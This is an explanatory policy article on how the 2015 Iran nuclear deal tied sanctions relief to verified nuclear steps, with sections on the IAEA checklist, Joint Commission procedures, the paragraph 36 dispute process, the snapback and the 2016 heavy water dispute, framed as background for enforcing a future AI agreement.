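# Sanctions relief and snapback in the Iran nuclear deal, and what they teach about enforcing an AI agreement

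## What did the 2015 Iran nuclear deal exchange, and why did it need its own means of enforcement?

Iran concluded the nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and let international inspectors check them. In return, the other participants lifted the sanctions they had imposed over that programme. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and from July 2019 Iran exceeded its limits. In August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) started the snapback, a procedure that restores earlier UN sanctions unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted. Most of the Council holds that the sanctions came back on 27–28 September 2025, but Russia, China and Iran deny it. Governments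 that want to limit advanced AI by agreement may also look for a reward for compliance and a way to withdraw it, and the deal is a detailed recent attempt at both.

The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), agreed between Iran and the E3/EU+3 (six powers and the EU), let Iran keep a nuclear programme. Iran reaffirmed that it would never seek nuclear weapons, and the others accepted that it would go on enriching uranium under limits. For 15 years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and hold no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched uranium. For 10 years, it would install no more than 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz, its main enrichment plant, all of them the basic IR-1 model.

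### Enrichment and breakout time

Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Iran does this with gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules move outward, leaving the gas near the axis richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands of them.

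Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched up to 5 percent, and the deal's 3.67 percent ceiling falls within that range. Research reactors use uranium enriched up to 20 percent, the level at which it counts as "highly enriched." Above 90 percent, uranium is weapons-grade. Before the war of 2026, Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. A nuclear security specialist told the Associated Press that a crude bomb is possible at that level, but that one light enough for a missile needs about 90 percent (*A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran’s nuclear program faces scrutiny*, republished by WTOP, 2026).

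These percentages are a poor guide to how much work remains. The physicist Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, sets out the arithmetic. The feed needed for each kilogram of product is

F/P = (xp − xt) / (xf − xt)

where xp, xf and xt are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the feed and the waste. With natural uranium as feed and waste at 0.3 percent, a kilogram of 5 percent fuel takes 11.75 kilograms of feed, and a kilogram of 93 percent bomb material takes 232. Most of the sorting therefore happens early, while there is still a great mass of uranium-238 to remove. Holdren measures the effort in separative work units. A kilogram at 93 percent costs about 202 units from a natural start. A plant that begins instead with 5 percent fuel needs 19.7 kilograms of it and only 58 more units, because 71 percent of the work went into making the fuel. At 60 percent, 97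 percent of the work is over.

By Holdren's figures, Iran could in theory have turned its 440 kilograms into material for 11 to 14 bombs with about 1,500 more units of work. Before the United States bombed them in June 2025, Iran's plants could do at least 60,000 units a year, so this would have taken roughly nine days.

A limit on the enrichment level would have achieved little without limits on the stockpile and the centrifuges. Holdren estimates that a relatively simple implosion bomb needs 20 to 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 percent, which would take some 400 to 500 kilograms of 5 percent uranium to produce. The 300 kilograms at 3.67 percent that the deal allowed would not have been enough for one bomb. Iran would have had to make up the difference by enriching natural uranium with a reduced number of slow centrifuges.

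Negotiators measured the combined effect of these limits by breakout time, which is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for the US Congress, reports that US officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the deal and one year under it. Its paper *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* adds that the limits would have kept breakout time at a year or more for at least 10 years.

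The breakout figure covers only the time needed to produce the nuclear material for a bomb. The Arms Control Association estimates in *Appendix D*, a guide to breakout calculations, that shaping the metal core, assembling the weapon and fitting it to a missile would take several months or longer. The figure also assumes that Iran would use plants that inspectors already monitored, although US agencies thought a secret plant more likely. A year was still useful for planning, because within that time inspectors had to detect a breach and governments had to agree on a response and make Iran feel its effects.

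### Inspectors and the Security Council

The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iran ratified the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 1970, giving up the right to acquire nuclear weapons. Under its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, it must declare its nuclear material and related facilities and admit inspectors to them. A further agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives the agency more power to look for undeclared sites. Iran signed its protocol in 2003, stopped applying it in early 2006, and promised in the deal to apply it again. It also accepted monitoring beyond both agreements, including 25 years of checks on its uranium ore concentrate and 20 years of surveillance of centrifuge parts.

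The IAEA can establish facts and report them, but others decide the penalties. In February 2006, after more than three years of investigation, the agency's Board of Governors reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions that every UN member must apply. A resolution needs the votes of nine of the Council's 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it.

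The UN Security Council then passed six resolutions on Iran: 1696 and 1737 in 2006, 1747 in 2007, 1803 and 1835 in 2008, and 1929 in 2010. Their central demand was that Iran suspend all uranium enrichment, along with other work that could yield material for a bomb, and let the IAEA verify the suspension. Four of the six (1737, 1747, 1803 and 1929) imposed sanctions, which grew from bans on nuclear and missile goods to an arms embargo, asset freezes and cargo inspections. Russia and China voted for all six, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*. Iran kept enriching, and in 2015 the powers settled for limits on enrichment instead of a halt.

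### Three layers of sanctions

By then UN sanctions were only one layer of three, and a different authority controlled each.

The UN sanctions bound all states, and only the Security Council could lift or restore them. Some of the EU sanctions copied the UN measures into European law, and others were the EU's own. A factsheet by the Council of the EU (2012) lists two of the heaviest additions, a ban on importing Iranian crude oil and a freeze on the Iranian central bank's assets within the EU.

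The United States had two kinds of sanctions on Iran. Primary sanctions restrict US persons, meaning American citizens, residents and companies. Secondary sanctions are generally aimed at non-US persons for dealings with Iran entirely outside US jurisdiction, according to OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions. A French bank that finances an Iranian oil sale breaks no French law, but it may lose its access to American banks. Secondary sanctions therefore let the United States cut Iran off from much of the world economy without a UN vote.

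The deal covered all three layers, but on unequal terms. The Security Council and the EU agreed to "terminate" their nuclear-related measures, in the EU's case in two stages. The United States agreed to "cease the application" of its own, which were mostly secondary sanctions. The primary sanctions largely stayed, and *Iran sanctions update*, by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, describes the relief from them as limited.

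### Legal form and calendar

No one signed the deal, and its participants described their undertakings as "voluntary measures". In November 2015 the US State Department told Representative Mike Pompeo in a letter that the document contained "political commitments" and was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement. The department argued in the letter, which Weybrecht (2015) quotes in *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment*, that success would depend on verification and on Iran's understanding that the United States could reimpose and increase its sanctions, rather than on legal force. The Obama and Trump administrations both took this view of the deal's status, although some lawyers have disputed it, as the Congressional Research Service (2018) notes.

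The UN Security Council made parts of the arrangement legally binding. Six days after the negotiators finished, it adopted *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which endorsed the deal and urged all sides to carry it out. Endorsing and urging impose no legal duty, but other paragraphs of the resolution open with "Decides, acting under Article 41", the article of the UN Charter on sanctions, and UN members must obey them. Those paragraphs ended the earlier resolutions once the IAEA had confirmed Iran's first steps, kept some arms and missile restrictions for a time, created the snapback and set an end date for the whole arrangement.

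The Council put no such duty on the United States to keep its own sanctions lifted. It only called upon all states to avoid undermining the deal. As Weybrecht points out, President Obama waived American sanctions under a power Congress had already given the presidency, and a successor could use the same discretion to bring them back. So international law backed the threat against Iran, but the most valuable part of Iran's reward depended on the choices of whoever was president.

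Relief and restrictions followed a calendar of named days.

| Day | Date | What it brought |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption Day | 18 October 2015 | The deal took effect, 90 days after the Council endorsed it, and preparations began. |
| Implementation Day | 16 January 2016 | The IAEA confirmed Iran's first nuclear steps, and the main UN, EU and US relief began. |
| Transition Day | Due 18 October 2023, or earlier if the IAEA concluded that all Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use | The EU was to end its remaining proliferation sanctions, the US administration to seek legislation ending certain others, and Iran to seek ratification of the Additional Protocol. |
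| Termination Day | Due 18 October 2025 | Resolution 2231 and the snapback were to expire, and the Council was to close the Iranian nuclear file. |

The resolution would not expire on the last date if the old sanctions had already returned. In the E3's view, they returned three weeks before that date. A joint statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office dates the return of the six resolutions to midnight GMT at the end of 27 September 2025.

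### Two fears

The deal was an unsigned set of political commitments, so an injured party had no obvious court to go to. The usual recourse would have been the Security Council, but Western governments feared that once it suspended its sanctions on Iran, Russia and China would block any attempt to restore them, as The Moscow Times reported in *U.S. Aims to Make Iran Nuclear Deal Immune to Russian, Chinese Veto* (2015) while the talks were still under way. Both countries had voted for all four sanctions resolutions between 2006 and 2010, but by 2015 they were vetoing resolutions on the war in Syria. Samantha Power, the US ambassador to the UN, said Washington wanted a way to restore sanctions that needed neither Russian and Chinese support nor a vote, because this was "a different world" from the one that had produced them. The United States and the EU could restore their own sanctions fairly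 easily, but they might never be able to restore the UN sanctions, which were the only ones that bound Russia and China.

Iran feared that it would give up much of its nuclear programme and not get sanctions relief in return. It had to act first, because relief would come only after inspectors confirmed that it had done its part. Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei made this complaint when he approved the deal in a letter of 21 October 2015, published by The Iran Primer in *Khamenei Approves Nuclear Deal*. He wrote that Iran had negotiated to have sanctions removed, yet their removal depended on Iran's future conduct, so it needed "solid and sufficient guarantees" against a breach by the other side. He asked for written declarations from the US president and the EU that the sanctions would be fully lifted. He also announced that Iran would treat new sanctions on any pretext, including terrorism and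 human rights, as a violation.

The deal gave Iran limited protection against renewed US sanctions. The United States promised its "best efforts in good faith" to sustain the deal, and its promise not to impose new sanctions covered only nuclear-related ones. The one remedy Iran could use on its own was to stop carrying out its commitments, and it put on record that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds for doing so. Renewed sanctions were a realistic worry, since several Republican presidential candidates were already vowing to repudiate the deal.

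Addressing the first fear was likely to make the second worse. If one government could restore UN sanctions without a vote, Russia and China could not protect Iran after a breach, but a government that wanted to end the deal could also restore them without a breach. Russia, China and Iran saw this during the talks and sought assurance that the United States could not force a snapback alone if the Republicans won in 2016. "We haven't found a mechanism that works for everyone yet," one diplomat said in May 2015, ten weeks before the deal.

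## How was sanctions relief tied to verified nuclear steps?

On 24 November 2013, Iran and the six powers agreed an interim accord, the Joint Plan of Action, which traded small nuclear steps for small instalments of sanctions relief while they negotiated a full deal. Under the full deal, reached in 2015, most of the relief came on a single day. Once the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had completed a list of nuclear tasks, the main UN, EU and US sanctions were lifted together.

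### The interim accord of 2013

The accord ran for six months and could be renewed only if both sides agreed. Under the terms in the Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action*, Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5 percent, convert half of its uranium gas enriched to 20 percent into oxide for reactor fuel, and dilute the rest. It also agreed to install no additional centrifuges, open no new enrichment sites and leave its unfinished reactor at Arak as it was. Inspectors gained daily access to Natanz and to Fordow, a smaller, heavily fortified enrichment plant. They had previously visited Fordow weekly and Natanz every two weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's record of the accord's progress.

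In return, Iran's existing customers could keep buying its oil at then-current levels. The United States and the EU suspended sanctions on petrochemicals and precious metals. The United States also suspended sanctions on Iran's car industry and issued licenses for spare parts for Iranian airliners. The core oil and financial sanctions stayed in place, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Joint Plan of Action*.

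The two sides' steps ran in parallel, so if either had stopped halfway, the other would have lost little. According to a White House summary published by the United States Institute of Peace, Iran had three months to dilute half of its uranium gas enriched to 20 percent and six months to convert the other half. Over the same six months, Iran would recover $4.2 billion of its own money from blocked accounts abroad, with a first payment of $550 million on 1 February 2014, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported in *US explains nuclear deal with Iran*.

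Western governments also decided for themselves when to grant sanctions relief. On 20 January 2014, the first day of implementation, the IAEA reported on Iran's opening steps. The United States and the EU began the relief only after studying the report and determining that Iran had done what it promised. Iran Watch's *Implementation of the Joint Plan of Action* (2014) contains the American statement of that day.

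The arrangement held for two years. The parties extended it in July 2014, November 2014 and June 2015 (IAEA, 2016). At the end of June 2015, Iran had 7,537 kilograms of gas enriched up to 5 percent, just under the ceiling of about 7,650, according to a Reuters report in the Financial Tribune. The ceiling applied at the end of each period, so the stock could exceed it in between.

But the accord mostly preserved the status quo. Iran kept all its centrifuges, and the powers kept their most damaging sanctions. Few companies would have built a refinery or opened a bank branch in Iran based on a suspension that might lapse in six months. A settlement required larger concessions from both sides, and one side had to make a large concession first.

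### What Iran had to finish

Iran had to complete a set of nuclear tasks before sanctions relief began. Paragraphs 15.1 to 15.11 of the deal's Annex V, which the UN Security Council attached to Resolution 2231, list the tasks but set no deadline for them. Relief would start once the IAEA had confirmed the last one, so much of the harm from any delay would fall on Iran. Iran took 90 days from Adoption Day, 18 October 2015, to complete the tasks.

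The "before" figures in the table come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (November 2015). The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (16 January 2016) confirmed that Iran had met each limit. A longer report with the same title, dated 26 February 2016, gives figures for the following six weeks.

| Item | Autumn 2015 | 16 January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
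| IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz, main plant | 15,420 | 5,060 |
| More advanced IR-2m centrifuges, same plant | 1,008 | None |
| IR-1 centrifuges at Fordow | 2,710 | 1,044, none enriching uranium |
| Enriched uranium gas | 8,305.6 kg, enriched up to 5 percent | No more than 300 kg, enriched up to 3.67 percent (other chemical forms count too) |
| Arak reactor | Unfinished, with a 40-megawatt design | Core vessel removed and its openings filled with concrete |
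| Additional Protocol | Not applied since February 2006 | Applied provisionally |

Across the two plants, the number of installed centrifuges fell by about two-thirds, from 19,138 to 6,104. Working capacity fell by less, because many of the machines had been idle. At Natanz, Iran had been feeding uranium into only 9,156 of the IR-1s and had never fed any into the IR-2ms. Iran removed machines quickly, taking out 4,112 IR-1s at Natanz by 15 November, four weeks after Adoption Day. It did not have to destroy the surplus machines, and most went into a second hall at Natanz, where the IAEA monitored them continuously.

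Iran reduced its uranium stock by diluting material to the natural level or selling it and shipping it abroad. It also had to deal with uranium oxide enriched to between 5 and 20 percent, left over from earlier production. Some of this became fuel plates for a research reactor in Tehran. By 16 January, Iran had irradiated all the plates, which made the uranium in them much harder to recover.

At the pilot plant in Natanz, where Iran tests new centrifuge models, research could continue as long as it produced no usable enriched uranium. Engineers welded the pipework so that the enriched and depleted streams flowed back together and no one could draw off the product. They disabled one production cascade (a linked group of centrifuges) by removing its rotors and injecting epoxy resin into its pipes.

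Iran removed all nuclear material from Fordow. It emptied one wing of centrifuges and kept 1,044 in the other, setting aside two cascades to make stable isotopes, which are not bomb material. Annex V gave Iran another year to finish clearing the site, so sanctions relief did not have to wait for that work. The IAEA verified the work on 15 January 2017, one day before the deadline (RFE/RL, 2017).

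The Arak reactor mattered because bombs can be made from plutonium as well as uranium. Arak would have run on natural uranium and heavy water, and a reactor of that kind produces plutonium in its fuel. Iran removed the calandria, the vessel that would have held the core, and filled its openings with concrete. It also promised to rebuild the reactor to a design that would not make weapons-grade plutonium in normal operation.

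The remaining tasks enabled inspectors to check all this later. Iran handed over an inventory of its centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows and declared everywhere it made them. It also let the IAEA install devices that measure enrichment as it happens and seals that report electronically if someone opens them.

The negotiators tied the relief to things that could be counted, sealed or filled with concrete. They left the broader judgement, that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use, for a later stage. None of the eleven items required the IAEA to find that Iran had no secret programme, and in November 2015 the agency still could not give "credible assurance about the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities in Iran". The list also did not include the findings of a separate inquiry into possible past weapons work, which the agency's Board closed on 15 December.

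### How the IAEA's report ended the UN sanctions

Resolution 2231 made verification of the checklist the legal trigger for sanctions relief. In paragraph 5, the UN Security Council asked the IAEA's Director General to report as soon as the agency had verified the actions in paragraphs 15.1 to 15.11. Under paragraph 7(a), the provisions of the Council's earlier resolutions on Iran "shall be terminated" "upon receipt" of that report.

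The Council had therefore voted in July 2015, six months before the sanctions ended. It did not need to meet again or agree that Iran had done enough, so no member had a second chance to use a veto. Director General Yukiya Amano issued the report on 16 January 2016. The report ended the UN sanctions "with immediate effect", as Rockwood (2016), a former IAEA lawyer, wrote.

Under the interim accord, American and European officials read the IAEA's report and then decided whether to grant sanctions relief. Under the final deal, the agency's finding determined whether UN sanctions were lifted. This gave Iran some protection against a government that might accept its concessions and then delay relief. It also protected the other side, since Iran could not declare itself compliant.

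The agency's report, on which sanctions relief depended, was five pages long. Albright and two colleagues at a Washington institute that tracks nuclear programmes called it "essentially an item-by-item checklist" and said it gave few details and left several questions unanswered (Albright, Stricker and Kelleher-Vergantini, in *Implementation Day Report*). For example, it confirms that the uranium stock was no more than 300 kilograms, but gives neither the exact amount nor the share that had gone abroad. Albright and colleagues still accepted that the extensive limits were in place. Their complaint was reasonable, because the missing details made it hard for outsiders to check the agency's work. A report that only confirms whether each step was done is hard for governments to reinterpret, but everyone else has to trust the inspectors who wrote it.

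### Termination, suspension and waiver

The UN, the EU and the United States all lifted sanctions on 16 January, but they did it by different legal means.

The UN Security Council ended the provisions of all six resolutions it had passed on Iran's nuclear programme between 2006 and 2010, and of Resolution 2224 of 2015. It replaced them with narrower restrictions, with end dates counted from Adoption Day. For five years, states needed its approval to sell Iran heavy weapons such as tanks and combat aircraft. They needed approval for missile technology for eight years and for most nuclear goods for ten. The Council released 36 people and organisations from the asset freeze, including Iran's atomic energy organisation, and kept the assets of the others on the list frozen for up to eight years. All these restrictions would end or ease early if the IAEA concluded that Iran's nuclear material was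 entirely in peaceful use.

The EU's sanctions rested on two legal acts, a Council decision that commits the member governments and a regulation that binds companies and banks directly. For most of the economic sanctions, the EU terminated the relevant parts of the regulation but only suspended the matching parts of the decision. From that day a European refiner could lawfully buy Iranian oil, although the political decision behind the old ban had not been repealed.

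The United States mostly waived its sanctions. The laws Congress had passed stayed in force, and the president used his authority under them to stop applying the penalties. He also revoked four executive orders and parts of a fifth, removed names from the Treasury's blacklists, and allowed some direct trade, including sales of passenger aircraft to Iran and imports of Iranian carpets and food.

Annex V had the EU and the United States prepare the sanctions relief in advance. After Adoption Day, the EU was to adopt its new regulation and the US president was to issue his waivers, both written to take effect on Implementation Day. Once Iran had completed its nuclear steps, it did not have to wait for Brussels or Washington to start drafting.

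The permanent steps were to come later. On Transition Day, the EU would terminate the measures it had suspended and lift its missile-related sanctions. The American and Iranian governments had started with what they could do on their own authority and would now ask their legislatures for the rest, though neither could promise approval. On Termination Day, the EU would remove any remaining measures.

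### How quickly each side could go back

These legal forms and the engineering involved affected how easily a government could reverse its concessions. The table shows what each side had conceded by 16 January 2016 and what reversing it would have taken. The times for the nuclear steps are rough estimates based on the IAEA's figures.

| What changed | How to reverse it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
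| Centrifuges put in storage | Reinstall them and refit the pipework | Probably months |
| Enriched uranium diluted or sold | Enrich natural uranium again | About four and a half years to replace all of it at Iran's average past pace |
| Arak core vessel filled with concrete | Build or buy another | Unknown, but probably years |
| Additional Protocol applied provisionally | Stop applying it | None, once Iran decided |
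| US sanctions waived | End the waivers | None, once the president decided |
| EU sanctions suspended or terminated | Revive the decision and pass a new regulation | As long as EU governments took to agree |
| UN sanctions terminated | Use the snapback | 30 days from notification |
| Oil revenue already paid out | No method | Not reversible |

The estimate of how long Iran would need to rebuild its uranium stock is based on the 15,525 kilograms of gas that the main plant at Natanz produced between February 2007 and October 2015, or about 1,800 kilograms a year. Better centrifuges would shorten the time. A single bomb would need far less than the whole stock, so US officials could put breakout time at one year even though full recovery would take much longer.

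Iran's conduct after the United States left the deal gives some idea of which steps lasted. The centrifuge limits did not last. The IAEA (2022) reported that by August 2022 Iran planned to add 21 cascades at Natanz to the 30 that the deal allowed. A month later Iran was enriching uranium to 20 percent at Fordow, partly with advanced IR-6 machines, according to The Cipher Brief's *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022). The work at Arak held up better. In March 2020 the IAEA (2020) still reported that Iran had disabled the old core vessel, although Iran's stock of heavy water had reached 132.7 tonnes, above the limit of 130.

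The heavy water limit depended on Iran's continued compliance, whereas pouring concrete at Arak was a single physical act. Iran had to export its surplus for as long as it kept producing heavy water. On 17 February 2016, less than five weeks after Implementation Day, its stock exceeded the limit, reaching 130.9 tonnes. Inspectors had already sealed 20 tonnes for export, and the shipment left a week later, so the excess was brief and had little military significance.

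The most valuable sanctions relief was also the easiest to withdraw, because a US president could end the waivers without any finding by the IAEA. Iran could expel inspectors or raise its enrichment level just as quickly, but recovering the 8,000 kilograms of enriched uranium it had given up would take longer.

### Whether Iran was paid too early

One objection to this sequence is that Iran collected most of its reward at the start. The main economic sanctions ended in exchange for 90 days of work, while the core limits on Iran's nuclear program still had 10 or 15 years to run. Little relief remained as an incentive. The EU's missile-related sanctions and the American promise to approach Congress mattered less to Iran's economy than oil sales and banking. Both steps were also due in October 2023 whether or not the IAEA had reached its broader conclusion by then. For most of the deal's life,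 the other participants could influence Iran only by threatening to withdraw relief they had already given.

The storage of the centrifuges adds to this worry. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, asked in its *Iran Deal Analysis* where the surplus machines would go and whether Iran would disconnect them or take them apart. In the end, they were to be disconnected and stored in another hall at Natanz, under seal or camera but still in Iran's possession. The powers, by contrast, could stop future oil payments but could not recover past ones. Even if UN sanctions returned, they would not apply to contracts that firms had lawfully signed beforehand.

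Iran had to act first. Until 16 January 2016, it had received only the limited relief of the interim accord. By that evening, it had removed two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, given up about 96 percent of its enriched uranium gas and disabled its reactor. If the United States and the EU had then refused to lift their sanctions, Iran would have given up years of production for nothing. The IAEA verified every step before any of the new relief began, and continued to monitor Iran afterward. The Arms Control Association reported that in February 2016 the US Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, told a Senate committee that the international community was "well postured to quickly detect changes to Iran's declared nuclear facilities".

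The reply is the stronger argument about the exchange of 16 January itself. Iran gave up things that would take months or years to rebuild, and it received waivers that a president could cancel in a day. Later events also support the reply. Iran had acted first, and it was left exposed when the United States stopped carrying out its side of the deal in May 2018. Iran had briefly exceeded the heavy water limit before then, but the growing series of breaches that the IAEA verified began in July 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Program and U.N. Sanctions Reimposition* (2025).

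The objection is stronger for the years after 2016. A deal that held back more sanctions relief until its fifth or eighth year would have given Iran more reason to keep to its limits. The United States would also have had more to lose by leaving, because it would have given up Iranian restraint for which it had not yet provided relief. But such a deal would have been harder to run. Iran wanted sanctions lifted before it gave up its stock of enriched uranium, and banks and oil companies needed to know that a contract would still be legal several years later. Each extra stage of relief would also have given a US president or Iran's parliament another chance to refuse to continue.

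## How were complaints about non-performance meant to be settled?

The checklist that triggered sanctions relief in January 2016 covered only the deal's first steps. The participants then had to work under the agreement for ten years or more, and some of its wording was open to dispute. They agreed to take complaints first to their own committee, the Joint Commission. A government that was still dissatisfied after about five weeks could stop carrying out its own commitments, go to the UN Security Council, or both.

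### The Joint Commission

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, publishes the Commission's rules as *Annex IV*. They give one vote each to eight members: Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The EU's High Representative for foreign affairs served as coordinator. The Commission was to meet every three months, and any participant could ask for an extra meeting, which the coordinator had to hold within a week, or within three days if the matter was urgent. The meeting of 13 December 2017 was the seventh since Implementation Day, according to the EEAS's *Chair's statement following the 13 December 2017 meeting* (2017).

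Complaints were only part of the Commission's work. Iran needed its approval for the new design of the Arak reactor, for prototypes of new centrifuge types and for any cooperation with another country on enrichment. The Commission could also give guidance on how to interpret the deal, and did so often in the first year.

Most decisions required consensus, so every member had a veto, including a member accused of a breach. Iran could block a finding that it had broken the deal even if the other seven members agreed, and the United States could likewise block a ruling against itself. Members also had to keep the proceedings confidential, sharing them only with one another and with invited observers, unless the Commission decided otherwise.

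### Access to suspect sites

The participants made decisions by consensus, with one important exception. If the IAEA suspected secret nuclear work at a place Iran had not declared, five of the eight participants could decide what Iran had to do about it.

The procedure is in Annex I of the deal, which the UN Security Council attached to Resolution 2231. The IAEA would first tell Iran why it was concerned and ask for an explanation. If the answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access in writing, with reasons. Iran could propose another way to resolve the concern. The two sides had 14 days from the access request to reach an arrangement. If they failed, the Commission had seven days to advise on the "necessary means", and Iran had three more days to carry them out.

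| Stage | Latest day, counted from the request for access |
|---|---|
| IAEA asks for an explanation and Iran replies | Before the count starts, with no deadline |
| Iran and the IAEA look for an arrangement | Day 14 |
| The Commission consults and advises, by consensus or five votes | Day 21 |
| Iran carries out the advice | Day 24 |

France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU together had exactly the five votes needed to prevail, even if Iran, Russia and China all voted against them. This was a concession by Iran, which could not be outvoted on any other question before the Commission. The concession weakened when the United States left, because the rule still required five votes. The Europeans had only four and would have needed Russia or China to vote with them.

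The 24 days began only with the request for access, so Iran could also gain time by answering the earlier questions slowly. The Commission could only advise, so if Iran kept the site closed on day 24, the other parties would have had to open a formal complaint, which could take another 35 days.

### Procurement and sanctions relief

Two working groups handled the subjects most likely to cause regular disputes. One reviewed Iran's purchases of nuclear goods and of equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses. The other dealt with Iranian complaints that sanctions were still hindering trade.

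A state that wanted to sell Iran a controlled item had to submit a proposal naming the buyer, the item's purpose and where it would be used. The six powers and Iran each had 20 working days to approve or reject the proposal, and any of them could ask for ten more. If nobody objected in that time, the proposal went forward. If someone objected, two members could refer it to the full Commission, which had ten working days to approve it by consensus. The recommendation then went to the Security Council and, under Resolution 2231, took effect unless the Council voted to reject it within five working days.

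These rules gave each power a simple way to block a suspicious sale and created a record of the sales that went through. Iran had to let the IAEA visit the places where the most sensitive items were used, and let the exporting state check how dual-use items were used. The group was to meet every three weeks, and the Commission was to report the group's decisions to the Security Council at least every six months.

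The group on sanctions lifting had much less power. If Iran believed that a nuclear-related sanction was blocking the promised relief, it first had to consult the government responsible. If that failed, either side could refer the problem to the group, which had 30 working days to "review and consult". After that, any participant could take the problem to the Commission. No one at any stage could order a government to change a sanction.

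Thirty working days is about six weeks, longer than the formal complaints procedure. An Iranian complaint that went through both processes in turn could take around 11 weeks, plus the time spent on opening consultations. An Iranian importer whose bank payment had failed might wait all that time and get only more consultations, while a seller of nuclear equipment got an answer by a fixed date.

### A complaint under paragraph 36

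Paragraph 36 of the deal contains the dispute resolution mechanism. Iran could use it to complain about any or all of the other parties, and any of them could use it to complain about Iran. Its wording does not provide for complaints among the other parties, such as one by France against the United States.

Suppose Germany believed Iran was running too many centrifuges. It would refer the issue to the Joint Commission, which had 15 days to resolve it. If the commission failed, any participant could pass the matter to the foreign ministers, who had another 15 days. Either Germany or Iran could also ask an Advisory Board for an opinion, alongside the ministers' review or instead of it.

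The Board would have three members, one appointed by each side in the dispute and a third who was independent. Paragraph 36 does not specify who would choose the independent member. The Board would have 15 days to give a non-binding opinion. The Commission would then have up to five days to consider the opinion and try one last time to settle the dispute.

| Days from referral | Who had the complaint | What they could do |
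|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | Joint Commission | Resolve it by consensus |
| 16–30 | Foreign ministers, the Advisory Board, or both | Ministers could resolve it, and the Board could give an opinion |
| 31–35 | Joint Commission | Consider the opinion and try again |
| After 35 | The complaining government | Stop performing, notify the Security Council, or both |

The Commission and the ministers could each extend their 15 days, but only by consensus, so an accused government could not stall without the complainant's agreement. From day 36, the complainant could act alone. If it was still unsatisfied and judged the breach to be "significant non-performance", a term the deal does not define, it could treat the issue as grounds to stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part". It could also notify the Security Council, which could lead to the snapback.

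Germany would therefore have made the complaint and also judged whether it justified a penalty. Iran could block any finding against it in the Commission, but not Germany's next step. The same applied in reverse if Iran was the one complaining. The Board was the closest thing to a neutral judge. Its opinion had no legal force, although the Security Council had said it intended to take it into account.

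This design made sense because governments rarely let an outside panel rule on their security, and because a complainant with a strong case did not have to wait years for a judgment. The words "in part" also allowed a limited response to a small breach. But the procedure did not establish who was right, so two governments could each declare the other in breach, go through the same steps and both stop performing their commitments.

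### The heavy water dispute

The first public quarrel over compliance was about heavy water, which would have let the original Arak reactor run on natural uranium. Iran had promised to export any heavy water it did not need. Under the deal, its needs were "estimated to be 130 metric tonnes" until the rebuilt Arak reactor started up.

After the brief overrun of February 2016, Iran exceeded that figure again in the autumn, by a smaller amount that caused more trouble. The IAEA reported that inspectors measured 130.0 tonnes on 25 October. On 2 November the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, raised his concern with Ali Akbar Salehi, who ran Iran's atomic energy organisation. Iran kept producing, and on 8 November it had 130.1 tonnes. The next day it told the agency it planned to export five tonnes, and within days it raised the amount to 11. The shipment left on 19 November, and the IAEA verified it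 at its destination on 6 December.

The two sides disagreed about whether Iran had broken a rule. Western governments treated 130 tonnes as a hard limit, and the US ambassador to the agency, Laura Holgate, insisted that Iran "strictly adhere to all commitments", according to Qantara's *U.S. and Iran clash over Tehran's testing of limit in nuclear deal*. Iran's representative, Reza Najafi, replied that the number was "only an estimate" and that an extra 1 or 2 percent was allowable, as the Financial Tribune reported. By that reading, Iran could have exceeded 130 tonnes by up to 2.6 tonnes, and it actually exceeded it by 0.1 tonnes.

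The wording of the deal favoured Najafi, but Iran had already accepted a stricter reading. The JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016), dated 14 January, approved an Iranian plan to send abroad "any heavy water in excess of 130 metric tonnes". The decision does not use the word "estimated". It covered only the stock Iran held before Implementation Day, so it did not fully settle the point, but it showed how Iran itself had applied the number.

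The same decision caused a second argument. It let Iran keep the surplus heavy water abroad until a buyer appeared, and Iran stored it in Oman. Albright and Stricker (2016), in *Heavy Water Loophole in the Iran Deal*, counted 81 tonnes sent there by December 2016. They argued that heavy water Iran still owned should count towards its limit wherever it was, and that Iran should have diluted the surplus or stopped producing it. They also objected to the United States buying 32 tonnes of the surplus, which they said rewarded Iran for overproducing.

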